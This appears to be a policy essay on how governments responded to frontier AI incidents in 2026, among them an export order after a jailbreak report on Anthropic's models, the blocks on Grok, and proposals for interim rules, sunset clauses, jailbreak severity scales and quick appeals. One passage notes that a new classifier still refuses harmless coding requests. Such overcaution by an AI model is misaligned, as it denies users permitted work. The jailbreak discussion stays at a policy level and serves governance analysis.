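| CAISI's access agreements | Mythos announcement, 7 April | About 2 weeks, under an older agreement | Voluntary agreement | Developers that signed | None needed; a developer can leave | Developers fixed flaws that testers found |
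| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Mythos announcement | 80 days | Executive order | No developer, formally | None | One release delayed by about 12 days |
| CISA's patching directive | Mythos announcement | 140 days to a three-day deadline | Information security statute | Federal civilian agencies | None known | No compliance figures yet |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Jailbreak report, 11 June | 1 day | Export Control Reform Act 2018 | Anthropic; all customers lost access | Only a lawsuit | One bypass fixed; no attack known to have been stopped |
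| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Mythos announcement | At most 98 days to receive reports | Executive order | No company | None published | No figures |
| EU AI Act | Mythos announcement | 139 days to the first formal requests | Statute proposed in 2021 | Developers of general-purpose models | EU Court of Justice | No restriction or fine yet |

Five of these times are measured from the Mythos announcement, and the other three from a narrower event. When both are measured from the Mythos announcement, the export order took two days longer than CISA's patching directive.

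### What the quick responses had in common

Every response that came within three weeks used a power or a relationship that already existed. Indonesia's ministry could already block online services, the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, and the Commerce Department could send is-informed letters. CAISI had been testing OpenAI's models since 2024. The review under Executive Order 14409, which started almost from nothing, took 80 days to affect a release.

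Having a power ready does not guarantee a quick response. Ofcom, which needs a court's approval to block a service, had made no finding nine months after opening its Grok case. The European Commission can restrict a model urgently but had not restricted any by December. The quickest compulsory measures were ones that a single ministry, commission or cabinet secretary could order alone, which also meant that nobody else was in a position to catch an order made by mistake or out of a grudge.

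When governments acted quickly, the company usually had no chance to respond. Malaysia was an exception because it heard from X before blocking Grok. CISA's directive is a better exception, because CISA issued it within eight days of the executive order but gave every agency the same published rules. CISA had an easier job than the Commerce Department because it was instructing other parts of the government and already had its catalogue of exploited flaws.

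Legal force did not predict durability. The non-binding testing agreements of 2024 survived a change of president, whereas the export order lasted 18 days.

There is no good evidence that misuse became rarer in any of the cases. Developers made most of the changes that did occur. The fastest repair on record followed a voluntary test, in which CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within one business day. Anthropic took about two weeks to fix the bypass behind the export order, although the two repairs may not have been equally difficult.

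### The argument for acting first

The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

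Open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, while the EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement. If a government always waited for a statute, attackers would already have downloaded the models it covered by the time it took effect.

Grok is the clearest case of harm occurring before new rules could be in place. Most of the damage occurred within days, too quickly for any legislature to respond. Fable 5 is the weakest case, because nobody has reported a victim of the jailbreak.

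Some advocates of early action propose milder measures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that comprehensive legislation may be years away and that the US government should meanwhile take steps that take few resources and have little downside, such as sharing threat intelligence with developers. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) recommends voluntary guidance first and formal technical standards later, as the research matures. These are good arguments for CAISI's agreements but much weaker ones for shutting down a product overnight.

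Early evidence is usually thin, and people may be harmed while a government waits for proof, but officials can sometimes get better evidence very quickly. On the day of the export order, Anthropic said it had already confirmed that other public models, including GPT-5.5, showed the level of ability described in the report. Anthropic had an interest in finding that result, but CAISI could have repeated the comparison. After a day or two of testing, the Commerce Department would have known whether the ability it was about to restrict was unusual. The department says it relied on the government's own evaluation, which remains unpublished.

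The remaining argument is that a government can undo an early measure if it turns out to be wrong, but the effects can outlast the measure. Withdrawing the order in June was legally easy, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did it with a letter. But the new classifier still refuses harmless coding requests, and European politicians still cite the episode as a reason to depend less on American AI. Courts can also cancel an order such as Pete Hegseth's to defence contractors, but they cannot easily restore the customers lost because of it.

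Reversibility is a stronger argument for acting early when a model is open-weight, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, while a government can restore access to a closed model. If anything justifies acting early on thin evidence, it is the imminent release of a dangerous model's weights. Yet the emergency measures of 2026 all applied to closed models and hosted services, where waiting a few more days would have been safer.

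*Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, distinguishes four problems that people often lump together when they blame slow responses on law falling behind technology. There may be no rule for some new conduct, or it may be unclear how an old rule applies. A rule may also cover too much or too little, or have lost its purpose.

The cases involved several gaps in the law. Europe had no specific ban on nudification tools until December 2026. It was unclear whether using a chatbot remotely counts as an export. Britain's Online Safety Act covered Grok's posts on X but not illegal images made in the standalone Grok service. Only some of these gaps need a new statute. For example, BIS, the export-licensing bureau, could have published a new interpretation of remote access in weeks, so developers would have known its position before June.

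### The argument for care

Officials have made errors by acting in haste. Lutnick's first letter depended on nationality checks that Anthropic could not carry out, so he needed a second letter to work around the problem. The Pentagon skipped steps its own rules required and lost in one of two courts.

Slow procedures also produce errors. California's legislature needed two attempts to pass a law on frontier models, and the law it passed, SB 53, still did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The main difference is how long the errors last. Lutnick could correct his mistake with a letter, but changing SB 53's definition of an incident would take another law.

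The evidence on hurried rules is better outside AI. A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and take comments before issuing the final one. It can skip both steps for "good cause", when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts disagree about what qualifies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*.

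In *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies issued 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without prior notice. Agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major rules in its sample that skipped notice. They often improved a rule when they answered comments after issuing it, but they left the comments on 26 of 77 rules unanswered, including one rule that had drawn 4,627 comments.

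GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), which covers January 2013 to January 2025, examined 116 major interim final rules. Agencies put such rules into effect first and usually invite comments later. They cited good cause for 82 of the 116, or 71%. Before the pandemic, agencies issued at most ten major rules a year through this and a similar fast procedure. They issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, and the number then fell back.

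Agencies also did less analysis in their hurry to issue the pandemic rules. They reported expected costs and benefits for only 18 of the 55 interim rules meant to relieve the effects of COVID-19, compared with 38 of 41 interim rules from before the emergency. GAO did not judge whether the agencies were right to hurry, and relief payments are much less useful if they arrive a year late.

Of the 116 interim rules, 64 never got a final version, which also supports the worry that temporary measures last. Some of the 64 probably didn't need one, since 30 of the 116 carried out a pandemic loan programme that has ended. Even so, the label "interim" is a poor guide to how long a rule will stay in force.

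The AI cases look only somewhat better on this point. Malaysia's block and the export order each ended within three weeks, but the Commerce Department can reimpose its controls, so any developer planning a launch still has to take the June order into account.

An order to a single company also gives other companies no rule to follow. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to all, S&P Global reported. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, raised a similar concern, asking whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expects more rules on frontier releases.

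Meeks's point fits the GPT-5.6 case. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's experience that refusing a request was risky, but it could not have learned which jailbreaks the government considers serious, because the letter did not specify them.

### How treating access as security narrows who decides

RUSI offers a broader explanation for these closed procedures, arguing that Washington is "securitising" access to frontier models. In security studies, securitising an issue means presenting it as a threat to survival, so urgent that a small group may decide it without the usual debate and disclosure.

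RUSI accepts that security agencies have good reasons to take an interest in these models, but it objects to letting a few people decide who may use them by criteria that outsiders cannot see. Most Americans have little say in such decisions, and foreign users have none. Officials may also concentrate on the newest closed models and neglect both open models and dull but important defences such as proper authentication. Because no shared standard exists, each developer negotiates alone, and a company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk is badly placed to refuse a "voluntary" request.

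Several of the cases fit this account. The NSA's director decides which models the executive order covers, and the list of trusted partners is secret. RUSI asks whether testers need at least 30 days for the review or whether that was just the period that could be negotiated. The earlier draft allowed 90 days, which suggests bargaining.

The Grok case fits less well. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot to protect privacy and vulnerable groups, not national security, but just as few people made the decision. Britain's AI institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", which RUSI counts as a sign of securitisation, but it has continued to publish unwelcome results about named American models. The number of people who decide seems to depend at least as much on the legal power they use as on whether the issue is called "security".

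The label matters more once someone challenges the decision. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, partly because it did not want to interfere with military procurement during a conflict. A ministry that blocked a chatbot over indecent pictures could not have relied on that reasoning.

### Interim rules and sunset clauses

Governments can combine speed and care by acting at once and consulting afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security has already used an interim rule for AI models, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which put controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models and asked for comments at the same time. According to Mayer Brown, the Trump administration then chose not to enforce it. Publishing the rule let every developer read it but did not make it durable.

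BIS also has a temporary category, 0Y521, for technologies that its control lists do not yet cover. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2012) created it to control such items while the government works out a longer-term rule or decides that none is needed. The Commerce Department needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments to add an item, and the classification normally lasts a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

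A 0Y521 classification for a model like Fable 5 would have brought in two more departments and let other developers see which features to worry about, but it would have given Anthropic little remedy. The law firm Arent Fox's alert *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs* notes that companies have no formal right to appeal a classification, which can last up to three years.

GAO's figures suggest that interim rules would be better if they expired unless the agency answered the comments by a set date. Legal scholars have long argued about such sunset clauses.

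In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that temporary laws suit new risks particularly well. The public and its representatives often overreact to a vivid new danger, and telling politicians to wait rarely works. A temporary law lets them act while putting off the long-term commitment until they know more. It may also make companies more honest, because a developer that misleads legislators about a risk will have to face them again when the law comes up for renewal.

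Kysar (2011) disputes that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The record of sunset clauses is mixed. Congress renewed most of the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, its response to the attacks of September 2001, but let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse.

An expiry date can also do harm, as it did when companies could not tell how long the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats would protect their reports to Gold Eagle. Expiry dates therefore seem better suited to orders that restrict people than to protections people need to rely on.

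Ackerman (2004), a law professor writing about terrorism, would make a state of emergency harder to renew over time. The executive could act alone for a week if the legislature was sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month renewal would need 60% of the vote, the one after that 70%, and any later ones 80%. Opposition members would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees and see the government's documents, so that the executive could not win votes by hiding its mistakes.

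Ackerman had mass detention in mind, but his voting deadlines can also be applied to government actions on AI. Under them, the export order would have needed a vote by 19 June if Congress was in session. The supply-chain designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, would have needed 80% support by December and would almost certainly have ended.

Ackerman also discusses the serious objection that officials with special emergency machinery will start using it for moderate crises. He answers that attacks will come too often for courts to handle in their usual way, by deferring in a crisis and tightening the law over the following decades. Alarming AI models arrive every few months, so the courts' method would work even worse for them. But that frequency also strengthens the objection, because a Congress that voted on every such model would soon treat emergencies as routine.

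### Triggers agreed in advance and published criteria

A government can also do the careful thinking before an emergency. Rosen and Covino propose a set of warning signs that AI abilities are approaching a dangerous level, each tied to a response such as stronger export controls. They also propose a council of experts, vetted in advance, that would start work once an incident passes a defined level of severity. CISA's directive already works roughly like this, since its table of deadlines was ready before attackers exploited the NetScaler flaw in August.

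Nothing similar exists for jailbreaks. In the post that announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic observed that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on one, and said it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what other available tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
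- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two, because weaker models found the same flaws and the method unlocked little else. It might score higher on effort, since Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

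A regulator should not adopt this scale unchanged. The companies whose models it would rate are writing it. It also compares a jailbreak with other available tools, so every jailbreak will look milder as open-weight models improve, even though having more tools doesn't make an attacker less dangerous. Still, even a disputed scale would have given officials and Anthropic something specific to argue about on 12 June.

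Publishing some triggers would help attackers. The usual solution is to publish the criteria and keep the sensitive details in a classified annex. This would suit the executive order's review, because secrecy matters far more for its hacking tests and threshold than for its procedure. Developers still could not work out their models' scores, so they would need a right to a prompt answer on whether a model is covered. The order already lets them ask, but it sets no deadline for the NSA's reply.

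RUSI concedes that standards bodies work more slowly than security officials. It suggests agreeing now on minimum disclosure and on published criteria for reviews and trusted status, and leaving formal standards until later. This seems realistic, since the White House could begin by publishing its unclassified framework.

### A quick appeal against the June order

BIS already offers a quick appeal against a different measure, the temporary denial order, which takes away a person's or company's export privileges to prevent an imminent violation. BIS can issue one quickly because it doesn't have to hold a hearing first. But according to *Temporary denials* in the eCFR, the official online text of the regulations, the order must be public, define the violation, explain why there was no hearing and end within 180 days unless BIS renews it. The person or company can appeal at any time to an administrative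 law judge, a hearing officer within the executive branch.

Is-informed letters have no such procedure. The dates below assume that they had one and that Anthropic appealed on Monday 15 June, and they allow for two federal holidays.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What the appeal rules would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Lutnick sends a private letter without reasons | A public order with reasons, lasting at most 180 days |
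| 15 June | Anthropic's engineers are in talks with officials | Anthropic files its appeal and evidence |
| 22 June | Both models are still offline | BIS has replied to the appeal |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the order | The judge recommends keeping, changing or cancelling it |
| 8 July | Fable 5 has been back for a week | The head of BIS makes the final decision |

The appeal would not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner. The judge's recommendation would have been due on the day Lutnick withdrew the order, and filing an appeal does not suspend an order. Anthropic might well have settled anyway, because it lost money and customers each day the model was offline.

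The government would, however, have had to give its reasons on the first day, in whatever detail secrecy allowed, instead of leaving them to anonymous officials and later testimony. By 22 June BIS would have had to answer Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same thing. If the case had continued, the final decision would have appeared in the Federal Register, where OpenAI and Google could have read what kind of jailbreak justifies an order.

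The appeal procedure would need two changes to work well for AI models. The head of BIS makes the final decision, so Kessler would have been ruling on a letter his own boss had signed. A decision by a judge outside the department would be more convincing. The procedure is also too slow for a product with so many users. A limit of five working days for the whole appeal would have produced a decision by 23 June, a week before the order ended. That limit seems feasible when the main evidence is a single report that the company had already checked by the evening of the order.

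Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, could not have used this appeal, because only the company named in the order can appeal. But the government would have published its reasons by the time Legion went to court on 23 June, so Legion could have challenged them there.
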